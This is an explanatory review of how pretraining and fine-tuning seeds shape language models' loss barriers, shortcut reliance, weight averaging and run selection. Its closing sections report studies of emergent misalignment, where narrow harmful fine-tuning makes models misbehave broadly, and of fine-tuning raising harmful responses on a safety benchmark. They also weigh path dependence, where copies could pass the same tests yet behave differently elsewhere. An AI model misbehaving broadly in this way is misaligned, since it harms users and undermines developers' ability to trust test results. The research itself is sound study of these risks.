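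On MNLI itself, RoBERTa's runs were more accurate than BERT's (86 percent on average against 84) but agreed less with one another. Two BERT runs typically shared about two thirds of their combined errors, and two RoBERTa runs about half. At these error rates, one run is right and the other wrong on about 6 percent of the sentence pairs for BERT and 9 percent for RoBERTa. Diender did not always use the same kind of graphics processor, which he warns may have added variation. He also used his own training script. A different script changed the barriers between CoLA runs, so some of the extra disagreement may not come from RoBERTa's pretraining.

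### Training the head first

In ordinary fine-tuning, the head starts out random, and the first error signals reach BERT's layers through it. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, proposed a two-stage method that avoids this. The first stage, linear probing, freezes the pretrained weights and trains only the head. The second fine-tunes the whole network, starting from the trained head.

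The first stage is a convex problem, so it has no separate basins. BERT's summary of an input, a list *h* of 768 numbers, does not change while BERT is frozen. If w_k is the head's row of weights for label *k* and *y* is the correct label, the loss on one example is

log Σₖ exp(w_k·h) − w_y·h

The first term, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, is convex in the weights, and the second is linear. Their combination is therefore convex, and so is its average over the training set, so no barrier can separate two heads. Two runs that reach the minimum can end with different heads only if those heads give the same predictions on every training example.

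Kumar and colleagues tested the method on image datasets. It had the best accuracy on all ten out-of-distribution test sets, averaging 68.9 percent, compared with 59.3 for ordinary fine-tuning and 66.2 for training the head alone. It also had the best average accuracy on in-distribution data, at 85.7 percent. The extra stage adds little computation, since training a head on frozen features is much faster than fine-tuning the network. In the ImageNet experiments, they kept the total computation equal by giving each stage half as many epochs as ordinary fine-tuning.

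When Juneja and colleagues applied the same method to BERT on MNLI, the convexity gaps became much smaller and the clear clusters disappeared, although one slight outlier remained. They had expected this, reasoning that a convex first stage should put every run into the same basin at the start.

Convexity alone is not a full explanation, because it applies only to the first stage. The loss is not convex in all of BERT's weights together, so the runs could still separate in the second stage. Ordinary runs also begin close together, since they differ only in the head. The CoLA runs even shared a random head, yet large barriers still separated one of them from the rest. It may therefore matter more that the head is already trained, so that the first error signals no longer pass through random weights. Comparing BERT runs that share a random head with runs that share a trained one could separate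 the two effects.

The effect on strategy was smaller than the effect on barriers. HANS-LO accuracy shifted only slightly when the clusters disappeared, but this is weak evidence that the clusters had little to do with strategy, because even moving all twelve lexical runs up to the syntactic mean would raise the overall average by only about 2.5 points. The experiment is good causal evidence that the way fine-tuning starts affects the barriers, but whether removing the barriers changes the strategies remains unclear.

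### Models pretrained from different seeds

The pretraining seed also causes variation. Across the five pretrained BERT-large models in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, it accounted for roughly a sixth of the variation on HANS. The study also found that reliance on stereotype-based shortcuts could change with either the pretraining seed or the fine-tuning seed.

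Most published results at the time relied on a few released checkpoints. *The MultiBERTs* released 25 copies of BERT-base, each pretrained from different initial weights and with a different order of examples. The release included the Multi-Bootstrap, a statistical procedure that resamples both seeds and test examples to estimate whether a result would probably hold for a newly pretrained BERT or only for the copies tested. Both studies showed that the pretraining seed still matters after fine-tuning, but neither identified which property of the pretrained models causes the difference.

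Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how pretrained models come to differ. They used the Pythia language models, for which several copies with different seeds are public, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. For each size, they compared the next-word predictions of five copies at many points in pretraining, on 4,662 tokens of text. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

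KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) log(p(s) / q(s))

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that two copies give to each possible next token *s*. The divergence is zero when the two copies make the same prediction, and it increases as their predictions move apart.

For about the first 16 training steps, all the copies gave almost equal probability to every token. By step 256, they had learned how common each word is and made very similar predictions. From then until about step 2,000, they began to use the context of each word, and their predictions diverged sharply even though every copy's loss kept falling. The predictions then slowly became more alike again, faster in the larger models, while the smallest models ended this stage about as far apart as they began it. Fehlauer and colleagues also saw the last two stages in the MultiBERTs. The public checkpoints of those models skip the first 20,000 steps,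 so they don't cover the earlier stages.

At the end of training, the copies' predictions were most alike for common words and for function words such as determiners and prepositions. They varied more for nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare tokens the copies differed more than they had at the start of training. Fehlauer and colleagues note limits including the small sample of text and the use of English only. They measured the models' predictions before fine-tuning, and two models with similar predictions may still respond differently to the same fine-tuning.

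### 278 pretrained models

Testing that possibility requires many pretrained models and a task whose solution is known. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park built an artificial world small enough that they could repeat pretraining 278 times. It contains 5,175 cities, each with a code name and a position on a map. The pretraining text consists of statements about the cities, such as the distance between two of them, written "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728". The text never gives the cities' coordinates, so a model has to infer them from the relations between cities. Each model was a six-layer transformer, and the seed set its initial weights and the order of its training data.

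Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on a new task, finding the signed angle between the line from one city to a second and the line from a third to a fourth. Answers within 10 degrees counted as correct. In the fine-tuning examples, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The test examples combined cities from both groups, so a model needed both groups on one map to solve them.

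The final pretraining losses of the 278 models were within 5 percent of each other, but their accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 7 to 50 percent. Guessing would score 6 percent, and always giving the most common angle would score 10 percent. Yang and Park counted a model as generalizing if it scored above 20.5 percent, and only 62 of the 278 did. The median accuracy on new examples from within a group was still 89 percent.

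Pretraining loss was a poor predictor of which models would succeed. Its correlation with accuracy on the mixed examples was −0.41, and only 2 of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 best. To remove the remaining differences in loss, Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 models from the point where each first reached the same loss on held-out data. Accuracy still ranged from 8 to 45 percent, and it had a correlation of 0.84 with accuracy after full pretraining, so the ranking was already largely set when the models reached that loss.

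### When the fine-tuning seed matters

Yang and Park also fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with 14 seeds each. The table gives percent accuracy on the mixed examples. Their labels are based on how well each model did in the main experiment.

| Pretrained model | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super | 33.6 | 39.2 | 44.6 |
| Good | 31.5 | 34.2 | 35.5 |
| Boundary | 16.9 | 22.8 | 34.7 |
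| Boundary | 13.9 | 23.1 | 30.8 |
| Boundary | 9.3 | 12.9 | 30.8 |
| Bad | 4.9 | 6.0 | 9.8 |
| Bad | 6.6 | 8.4 | 9.8 |

The best models generalized with every fine-tuning seed and the worst ones with none. The fine-tuning seed determined whether a model generalized only for the boundary models. The pretraining seed explained 90 percent of the variance in this experiment, but that figure is too high for models in general because Yang and Park chose the seven models to cover the whole range. With 43 pretrained models drawn at random and ten fine-tuning seeds each, the pretraining seed explained 74 percent, which is the better estimate.

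This is still far more than the sixth of the variance that the pretraining seed explained for BERT-large on HANS. The experiments differ in model, data and task, and any of these could explain the gap. BERT may be a boundary case for HANS-LO, with weights that make a syntactic strategy possible but not likely. This would fit Diender's results, in which the seed matters most for constructions that a model half solves. Nobody has tested the analogy directly.

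The pretraining seed sets both the initial weights and the order of the data. To find out which matters, Yang and Park took the initial weights and data orders of ten models and pretrained all 90 new combinations. A model's original score did not predict how well its initial weights did with other data orders (correlation −0.12) or how well its data order did with other initial weights (0.02). Yang and Park conclude that a good result depends on the combination. But with only one run per combination, the experiment cannot show whether certain weights and orders suit each other or whether the result is extremely sensitive to any change early in pretraining.

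### Changing the representation directly

The results so far are correlations between pretrained models and their later behaviour. Yang and Park proposed that the cause is the *representation*, the internal activations with which a model encodes each city. They tested this by changing the representation and measuring the effect on fine-tuning.

In the first test, they added each city's true coordinates to the model's activations during both pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mixed examples rose from 17 to 90 percent. When they shuffled the coordinates, so that each city had a consistent but wrong position, accuracy stayed at 17 percent. The improvement therefore came from the correct map, not just from a unique label for each city.

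In the second test, they copied the representation of a successful model, the teacher, into an unsuccessful one. They continued to pretrain the unsuccessful model while adding a term to its loss:

‖h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_teacher)‖²

Here h₅ is the list of activations after the fifth of the six layers, *x* is ordinary pretraining text, θ is the weights of the model being changed and θ_teacher is the fixed weights of the teacher. The term penalizes the model for encoding the text differently from the teacher. The term stayed on during fine-tuning, and the gains were much smaller without it.

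For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate the teacher's predictions instead of its activations. The table gives the percentage accuracy of two unsuccessful models on the mixed examples.

| Treatment | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| Imitating the teacher's predictions | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Imitating the teacher's predictions, with five times the weight | 11.0 | 10.4 |
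| Imitating the teacher's activations | 28.0 | 27.1 |

Imitating the teacher's predictions raised the models' agreement with the teacher on the most likely next token from 81 percent to 83–84 percent, but they generalized no better. Two pretrained models can therefore make very similar predictions and still generalize differently after fine-tuning, so the kind of agreement that Fehlauer and colleagues measured is not enough to show that the pretraining seed no longer matters.

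In the third test, the starting point prevented generalization with every fine-tuning seed tried. The models' pretraining text never related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere, and none of 30 fine-tuning runs generalized to mixed examples. When Yang and Park supplied the missing relations after pretraining, the two maps still did not merge, and none of 25 runs generalized. Copying the activations of a teacher that had seen both groups together raised accuracy from 8 to 32 percent.

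These tests are causal evidence because Yang and Park changed the representation and the outcome changed with it. But copied representations raised accuracy only to about 28 percent, compared with 90 percent for the true coordinates. Yang and Park also could not identify which property of a representation makes it good. Simple geometric summaries of the pretrained activations hardly correlated with the outcome.

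Yang and Park also scored each model with a version of fine-tuning that limits how fast its activations can change. When they copied 274 teacher models in turn into one unsuccessful model, the gain increased with the teacher's score on this restricted test (correlation 0.70). In a smaller experiment with 29 teachers, the gain did not increase with the teacher's score under ordinary fine-tuning (correlation −0.21). Their explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning can itself reshape a good representation. If so, a model's ordinary score depends on both the representation it started with and how much of it survived.

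That explanation is consistent with the argument for training the head first, which also aims to protect pretrained features. Models that generalized better also tended to change their weights less during fine-tuning, with a correlation of −0.40. But protecting the features is not enough if they are poor to begin with. One unsuccessful model stayed between 6 and 9 percent under every tested restriction on how far the activations could move.

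### The Pythia replication

Yang and Park repeated the copying test with real language models, using Pythia models of 160 million and 410 million weights, each available in ten copies with different pretraining seeds. They invented 400 people, 60 cities and 20 countries, and fine-tuned the models on sentences stating which city each person lives in and which country each city is in. For 240 of the people, the training text also included questions about which country they live in. The test asked which country each of the other 160 people lives in, and answering requires combining two facts. The models scored zero before fine-tuning, and chance is 5 percent.

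With ordinary fine-tuning, the ten copies scored between 21 and 32 percent at the smaller size and between 30 and 54 percent at the larger one. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger Pythia models make more similar predictions, but here the larger models differed more. The two results are compatible because one concerns predictions and the other concerns learning a new task. The ranges are weak evidence about pretraining because Yang and Park used a single fine-tuning seed for each copy in these measurements, which doesn't separate the effect of the pretraining seed from that of the fine-tuning seed.

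Copying activations from a stronger copy into the worst 160M copy raised its accuracy from 22.2 to 40.3 percent. A control that kept the model's activations close to its own starting activations reached 25.6 percent. For two weak 410M copies, the same method at layers 20 and 22 of 24 beat the control in 22 of 24 settings. The method worked only at deep layers and with a light penalty. Yang and Park changed the layers and the penalty after an earlier attempt at layers 8 and 12 of the larger model failed. The deep-layer gains are large and consistent across fine-tuning seeds, but a test on a new task with the settings fixed in advance would be stronger evidence.

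The replication extends the causal result to models pretrained on natural text, though the fine-tuning task is still artificial. It does not test whether the pretraining seed matters more than the fine-tuning seed in language models. Yang and Park also report no loss barriers between fine-tuned models, so their results concern how well a model generalizes, not which basin it reaches.

### Several starting points for BERT

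No one has yet measured how many clusters appear when fine-tuning starts from different pretrained copies of BERT. The 25 models released with *The MultiBERTs* make this possible. Fine-tuning each of them 20 times on MNLI would take 500 runs. Juneja and colleagues needed about five GPU-hours per run on QQP, a dataset of about the same size, so the total would be about 2,500 GPU-hours. Neurons are ordered differently in different copies, but clustering each copy's runs separately would avoid this problem. It would require comparing 190 pairs of runs per copy, or 4,750 in all, slightly fewer than the 4,950 pairs in the original study.

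If each run had a 12 percent chance of landing in a lexical cluster, whichever copy it started from, the probability that a copy's 20 runs included no lexical ones would be 0.88²⁰ ≈ 0.08, so about two of the 25 copies would have none by chance. If many more had none, or if some had mostly lexical runs, the pretrained weights would determine which basins fine-tuning can reach. If the proportions were similar across copies, the clusters would be a more general result of fine-tuning BERT on MNLI, and the seed would matter in much the same way whichever copy a developer started from.

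## Evidence from newer models, and what it means for averaging and trusting them

Unlike BERT and RoBERTa, which choose one of a few labels, the generative models now in wide use write text. There seems to be no published study that fine-tunes a hundred copies of a generative model, measures the barriers between them and scores each copy on a diagnostic set, as the two main BERT studies together did. But several papers from 2025 and 2026 report results for a handful of seeds, and two from November 2026 tested straight lines between models trained with different seeds.

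### Results for individual seeds

The closest match to the BERT result comes from speech recognition. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) adapted the same language model to speech six times, using 460 hours of recordings and a different seed each time. On held-out recordings from LibriSpeech, the in-distribution set, the six runs' word error rates (roughly the number of wrong words per hundred) were within 0.04 points of one another. On Common Voice, a different collection, they spanned 8.57 points, and a run's LibriSpeech score did not predict how well it did there.

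A larger model, Granite-Speech-8B, showed the same pattern. Its three seeds differed by up to 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 on Common Voice. The spread on Common Voice is smaller partly because there were fewer seeds, since the range of three random draws is usually about two thirds of the range of six.

None of the speech runs started with a random classifier head, so the seed could affect them only through the order of the training examples and through dropout, which switches off random units during training. When the researchers retrained four seeds without dropout, the result was consistent with example order being the main cause. Runs can therefore diverge without a random head, as the CoLA outlier had already suggested.

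Safety behaviour also varies with the seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports scores on SORRY-Bench, a test of harmful responses, for five copies of each model fine-tuned on each dataset. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with a billion weights, fine-tuned for four epochs on a dataset called Dolly, scored from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. But fine-tuning made every model substantially more harmful than the original, whatever the seed.

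The most stable results come from a larger model trained on mathematical reasoning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base with three seeds on the same set of worked solutions. The table gives scores before fine-tuning and at two points during it, with the standard deviation across seeds.

| Test | Before | Step 20 | Step 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 77.8 | 68.2 ± 0.5 | 93.4 ± 0.2 |
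| GPQA-D (science questions) | 41.8 | 29.3 ± 0.9 | 51.7 ± 0.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 61.8 | 40.8 ± 3.6 | 72.8 ± 0.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.2 | 35.6 ± 0.5 | 61.7 ± 1.6 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 94.4 | 49.8 ± 1.8 | 88.6 ± 0.6 |

All three runs got much worse early on and then recovered, and by step 160 they differed by only a point or two on most tests. This is good evidence that the runs followed the same broad course, but weaker evidence that they learned the same strategy, because the tests cover many kinds of question and none isolates a shortcut. Broad scores can hide large differences on one kind of example, as overall HANS accuracy did for BERT.

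### Straight lines between seeds of a decision model

Khan, R and P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, studied Laya, a model with 421 million weights that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Each answer option has a name and a written description. Laya reads everything at once and scores the options without writing any text, so it is closer to BERT than to a chatbot. They fine-tuned it four times with the same recipe and different seeds, then measured the accuracy of models at eleven points on the line between the weights of two of the runs, including both endpoints.

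Both runs scored 92.6 percent on 743 test questions, and the lowest-scoring point on the line between them scored 91.9. The barrier is 0.7 points, or about five questions, with a 95 percent interval from 0.1 to 1.5. This dip is probably noise, because the lowest of nine noisy scores tends to fall below the ends even if true accuracy is constant along the line. The dip also came at the first point after one end, while a barrier between two basins would normally peak further in.

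A second pair came from a recipe that also trained the model on questions with rewritten option names. These runs scored 91.9 and 93.0 percent, and the lowest score on the line between them was 92.3. Khan and colleagues report a barrier of 0.1 points because they subtract that lowest score from the average of the two runs' scores, but accuracy on the line never fell below that of the worse run.

These tests show no clear sign of separate basins, but they could easily have missed a small one. If 12 percent of Laya runs fell in a minority cluster, as on MNLI, four seeds would all belong to the same cluster about 60 percent of the time. The starting point also made a single basin more likely. Every run began from a released version of Laya that already scored 72.9 percent, so its scoring layers were not random. When Juneja and colleagues gave BERT a trained head before fine-tuning, its clear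 clusters disappeared.

The Laya runs still behaved differently. Any two of the four seeds disagreed on 9.5 percent of test decisions on average, although their accuracy was nearly the same. Their scores differed more on a test that moves the option names onto the wrong descriptions, so that a model relying on names gives wrong answers. Two seeds scored 37.1 and 44.8 percent. A third scored about 33 percent, calculated from the published gains. Like HANS, this test measures reliance on a shortcut, and the results show that runs with little or no barrier between them can differ in that reliance.

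### Lines between adapters in 18 models

The second line test covers 18 generative models, with up to 27 billion weights, but it did not interpolate between fine-tuned models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, froze each model and trained a *shift adapter*, which is a single list of numbers for each layer. The model adds the list *b* for a layer to that layer's activations, in the same way for every input:

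h → h + b

They trained shift adapters for nine behaviours, such as answering in French, answering in bullet points or copying the input, with three seeds each. They then mixed the lists from two seeds,

b_α = αb_A + (1 − α)b_B,

and measured how well the model showed the behaviour at five points on the line. The model's own weights were identical at every point. The lowest point kept a median of 99 percent of the improvement that the two adapters produced, while a line towards a random direction of the same length kept almost none of it. Some connected adapters pointed in very different directions, with an average cosine similarity as low as 0.13 for one model.

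This is strong evidence that different seeds find connected adapters, but only indirect evidence about connected models. An adapter for a model with 1.5 billion weights has about 40,000 trainable parameters, so runs have far fewer ways to differ than in full fine-tuning. The test also measured whether the model had learned the behaviour it was trained on, so it is closer to an ordinary test than to a diagnostic one.

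Gröger and colleagues give a reason to think that the result matters for fine-tuning in general. On 17 tasks, shift adapters averaged 74.6 percent accuracy and LoRA, a common method that freezes the model and trains small added matrices, averaged 74.5, compared with 62.0 before training. Full fine-tuning also moved the activations in mostly the same direction for all inputs, and this shared shift made up 81 percent of the squared change. They conclude that the pretrained model already has the ability and that fine-tuning mainly switches it on. If so, there is little reason to expect different seeds to produce different strategies.

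However, the remaining 19 percent depends on the input and could include a difference between strategies, because a model that relies on word overlap needs to treat only a few kinds of sentence differently from one that relies on syntax. Adapters also connected least well for behaviours that the pretrained models could not already perform. On lines between adapters for a letter cipher and for an arbitrary word table, the lowest points kept 90 and 94 percent of the gain. Seeds may therefore diverge more when fine-tuning has to teach something new, though these dips are small.

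### Averaging the weights of several runs

Developers sometimes average the weights of several fine-tuned runs, which is called *model souping*. The average of two runs is the midpoint of the straight line between them. *Model Merging* (2026) explains that averaging does not hurt performance when the runs are linearly connected. When a barrier separates them, the midpoint can lie on it, so the averaged model can perform poorly even if both runs are excellent.

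The risk grows with the number of runs. If 12 percent of runs belong to a minority cluster, the chance that *k* random runs all come from one cluster is

0.88ᵏ + 0.12ᵏ,

which is 79 percent for two runs, 53 percent for five and 28 percent for ten. The damage need not grow as fast, since one lexical run among ten contributes only a tenth of the average and may leave it well short of the ridge. Staying in one cluster is no guarantee either. Juneja and colleagues found higher loss in the middle of triangles of BERT runs that all had similar HANS-LO accuracy.

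Averaging helps when the runs share a basin because it removes some of the random part of fine-tuning. The weight changes of two Laya seeds had a cosine similarity of 0.42. If each change consists of a shared part and independent noise, about 42 percent of its squared length is shared and 58 percent is noise. Averaging four runs divides the noise's squared length by four, to 14.5 percent of the original total, so the shared part rises to about 74 percent of the remainder (42 out of 56.5). The averaged model also takes the same compute to run as a single model, unlike an ensemble of all four.

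The early successes of souping came mostly from image models. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes gains for large image models on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests. The barriers between BERT runs suggested that averaging would work less well for text models, but the post also cites a later study in which it worked for RoBERTa.

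The Laya results are more encouraging, but the gains are small. Averages of two plain seeds were 0.4 points more accurate than their members (interval −0.2 to 0.9), and the average of all four was 0.3 points more accurate (−0.6 to 1.3). Khan and colleagues conclude that averaging seeds doesn't hurt accuracy or measurably improve it. But in their own results for the recipe with rewritten names, averages of two seeds gained 1.1 points in ordinary accuracy (0.6 to 1.7) and 1.6 points on the swapped-name test (0.8 to 2.5).

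Seeds mattered more when Khan and colleagues combined models fine-tuned for four different skills. Averaging the four models kept 52 percent of their separate gains, and replacing one with a copy trained from another seed changed that figure by up to 8 points. A single model trained on all the data achieved 120 percent of those gains. They estimate that only about 3 percent of the squared difference between a specialised model and the plain one comes from the special training data, and the rest is noise from the seed. The result of combining models this way therefore depends heavily on which runs are used.

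### Choosing a run by validation accuracy

A developer who doesn't average has to pick one run, usually the one with the best validation score. Validation data are normally made in the same way as the training data, so runs that learned different strategies give nearly the same answers on them. In the speech experiments, the spread in validation scores was 0.04 points, which gave almost no basis for choosing between runs.

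The loss from choosing this way can be estimated for BERT. Suppose a developer fine-tunes ten copies on MNLI and keeps one, and that scores follow a bell curve. The best of ten draws lies on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and HANS-LO accuracy has a mean of about 28 percent and a standard deviation of 12.3 points. Choosing by HANS-LO accuracy itself would give a run that scores about

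28 + 1.54 × 12.3 ≈ 47 percent.

Choosing a run by MNLI accuracy multiplies the gain by the correlation between the two scores. That correlation was 0.49 in the 100 BERT-base runs, which gives about 37 percent. For BERT-large, the rank correlation between MNLI and HANS accuracy was only 0.07, and a correlation that low would give about 29 percent, barely better than picking at random. Without a diagnostic test, a developer can't tell whether validation accuracy will help somewhat, as in the first case, or hardly at all, as in the second.

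Choosing by a diagnostic set works better, but someone has to know which shortcut to test for. The chosen run's score on that set will also be too optimistic, so a fair estimate needs a second set. Changing the fine-tuning is a partial alternative. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, in-distribution accuracy predicted generalization somewhat better when the procedure limited how fast the model's activations could change (a correlation of 0.67 rather than 0.51).

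### The cost and value of more seeds

Most studies of large models train with only one seed. According to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which used three seeds to study cognitive biases in language models, comparisons across seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models takes so much computation. Studies that cover many models need even more. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) introduces a benchmark for *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. It covers eight models and thirteen datasets, with one seed for each of the 104 combinations, and using five seeds would have required 520 runs.

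The benchmark's reported uncertainty covers the choice of test questions but not the variation between runs, a limitation stated in the paper. The benchmark shows large differences between models, with no clear relation to model size. Some of those differences could come from the seed, since the Llama model's harmfulness moved by 9 points on a 100-point scale with no change in the model or the data.

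Variation between seeds can easily hide a small difference between two methods. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026) studies distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. A new prompt format seemed to improve accuracy by 3.78 points, but the old and new formats had been tested on different data splits. On the same split, with three seeds each, the new format scored 2.70 points lower. Individual runs ranged from 67.6 to 87.4 percent on the same 111 test items, and the standard deviations for the two formats were 6.3 and 10.9 points. With that much variation, reliably detecting a true difference of 2.7 points would take about 170 seeds per format.

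Some of the distillation methods also failed outright on a third to two-fifths of seeds. Unlike a hidden strategy, these failures show up on an ordinary test once someone trains enough seeds.

Several seeds are much better at showing how widely runs vary than at finding a rare kind of run. The chance that *n* seeds include at least one from a 12 percent minority is 1 − 0.88ⁿ:

| Seeds | Chance of at least one minority run |
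|---|---|
| 1 | 12% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 5 | 47% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 24 | 95% |

A study with three seeds, the usual number, would miss a cluster like the lexical one about two times in three. A mean or majority vote across seeds can hide the cluster even when it appears, so extra runs are more useful if the study reports each run's score. Extra runs are practical for small models. Retraining Laya takes about five minutes on a consumer graphics processor, so 24 seeds would take two hours.

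### The argument from path dependence

A training process is *path-dependent* if details that ought to be irrelevant, such as the order of the examples, change the outcome. Some alignment researchers worry that fine-tuning large language models is path-dependent. Two separately fine-tuned copies of an assistant could then pass the same tests but behave differently in situations the tests don't cover, so a developer who had studied one copy carefully could not assume that the next would behave the same way.

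*Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* makes the case in four steps:

1. Models that are linearly connected tend to use similar mechanisms, so a process that always produces connected models is roughly path-independent.
2. Fine-tuned BERT models are often disconnected, while RoBERTa and T5, which had much longer pretraining, give connected ones.
3. The largest language models see their pretraining data only once, so they are far from convergence, like BERT.
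4. Fine-tuning them should therefore be path-dependent, and runs will generalize differently out of distribution.

As further evidence, its author cites OpenAI's work on learning to summarize from human feedback, where researchers trained reward models, which score outputs, with 3 to 10 seeds and kept the best. This shows that the seed affected the score used for selection, but not that the runs had different strategies.

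The second and third steps are the weakest. RoBERTa does not clearly count as a connected model, since the gaps between its runs were about as large as BERT's. Kwok and colleagues' results for OLMo-1B also go against the argument, because more pretraining raised the barriers. The number of passes through the data is a poor measure of convergence when the amounts of data differ so much. One pass through trillions of tokens may bring a model closer to convergence than many passes through BERT's 3.3 billion words.

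The main reply accepts the link between pretraining and path dependence but doubts that current models are like BERT. The same post suggests that in a heavily pretrained model, one set of features may stand out as the most useful for a new task, so every run uses it and ends in the same basin. The results from Qwen3, the shift adapters and Laya are all compatible with this explanation, but none of them tests it directly in a large fine-tuned model.

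In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to find a second basin for a safety-relevant behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, which makes it misbehave more widely, and tried to push it into a different solution by varying the learning rate, sometimes repeatedly raising it again after lowering it. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score, which would suggest that a less harmful solution fits the data equally well. The largest difference they found shrank steadily as they tested the models on more samples, as it would if it were mostly measurement noise.

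This supports the one-basin view for one model and one dataset. But Zhang and colleagues varied the schedule, not the seed, and did not interpolate between runs. They note that the runs could be in different minima that all produce misalignment.

Even if newer models do favour one basin, they may not be trustworthy, because the shared basin can be a bad one. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, every schedule led to a model that misbehaved broadly, and the Alignment Forum post also notes that a path-independent process need not follow a good path. Consistent results would make such a problem easier to find, though, because a developer could learn about the other runs by studying one.

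Models in the same basin can also behave differently. Most of the variation in HANS-LO accuracy lay within BERT's syntactic cluster, and the Laya seeds differed by about 12 points on swapped names even though averaging them lost no accuracy. The alignment argument therefore requires only that runs look alike on ordinary tests and behave differently elsewhere, whether or not they share a basin. The speech models are the clearest recent example. There is much less evidence that runs differ in their *dispositions*. None of these studies found one seed that produced a safe model and another that produced a dangerous one. The closest result is the Llama experiment, in which all five copies became more harmful and differed only in how much.
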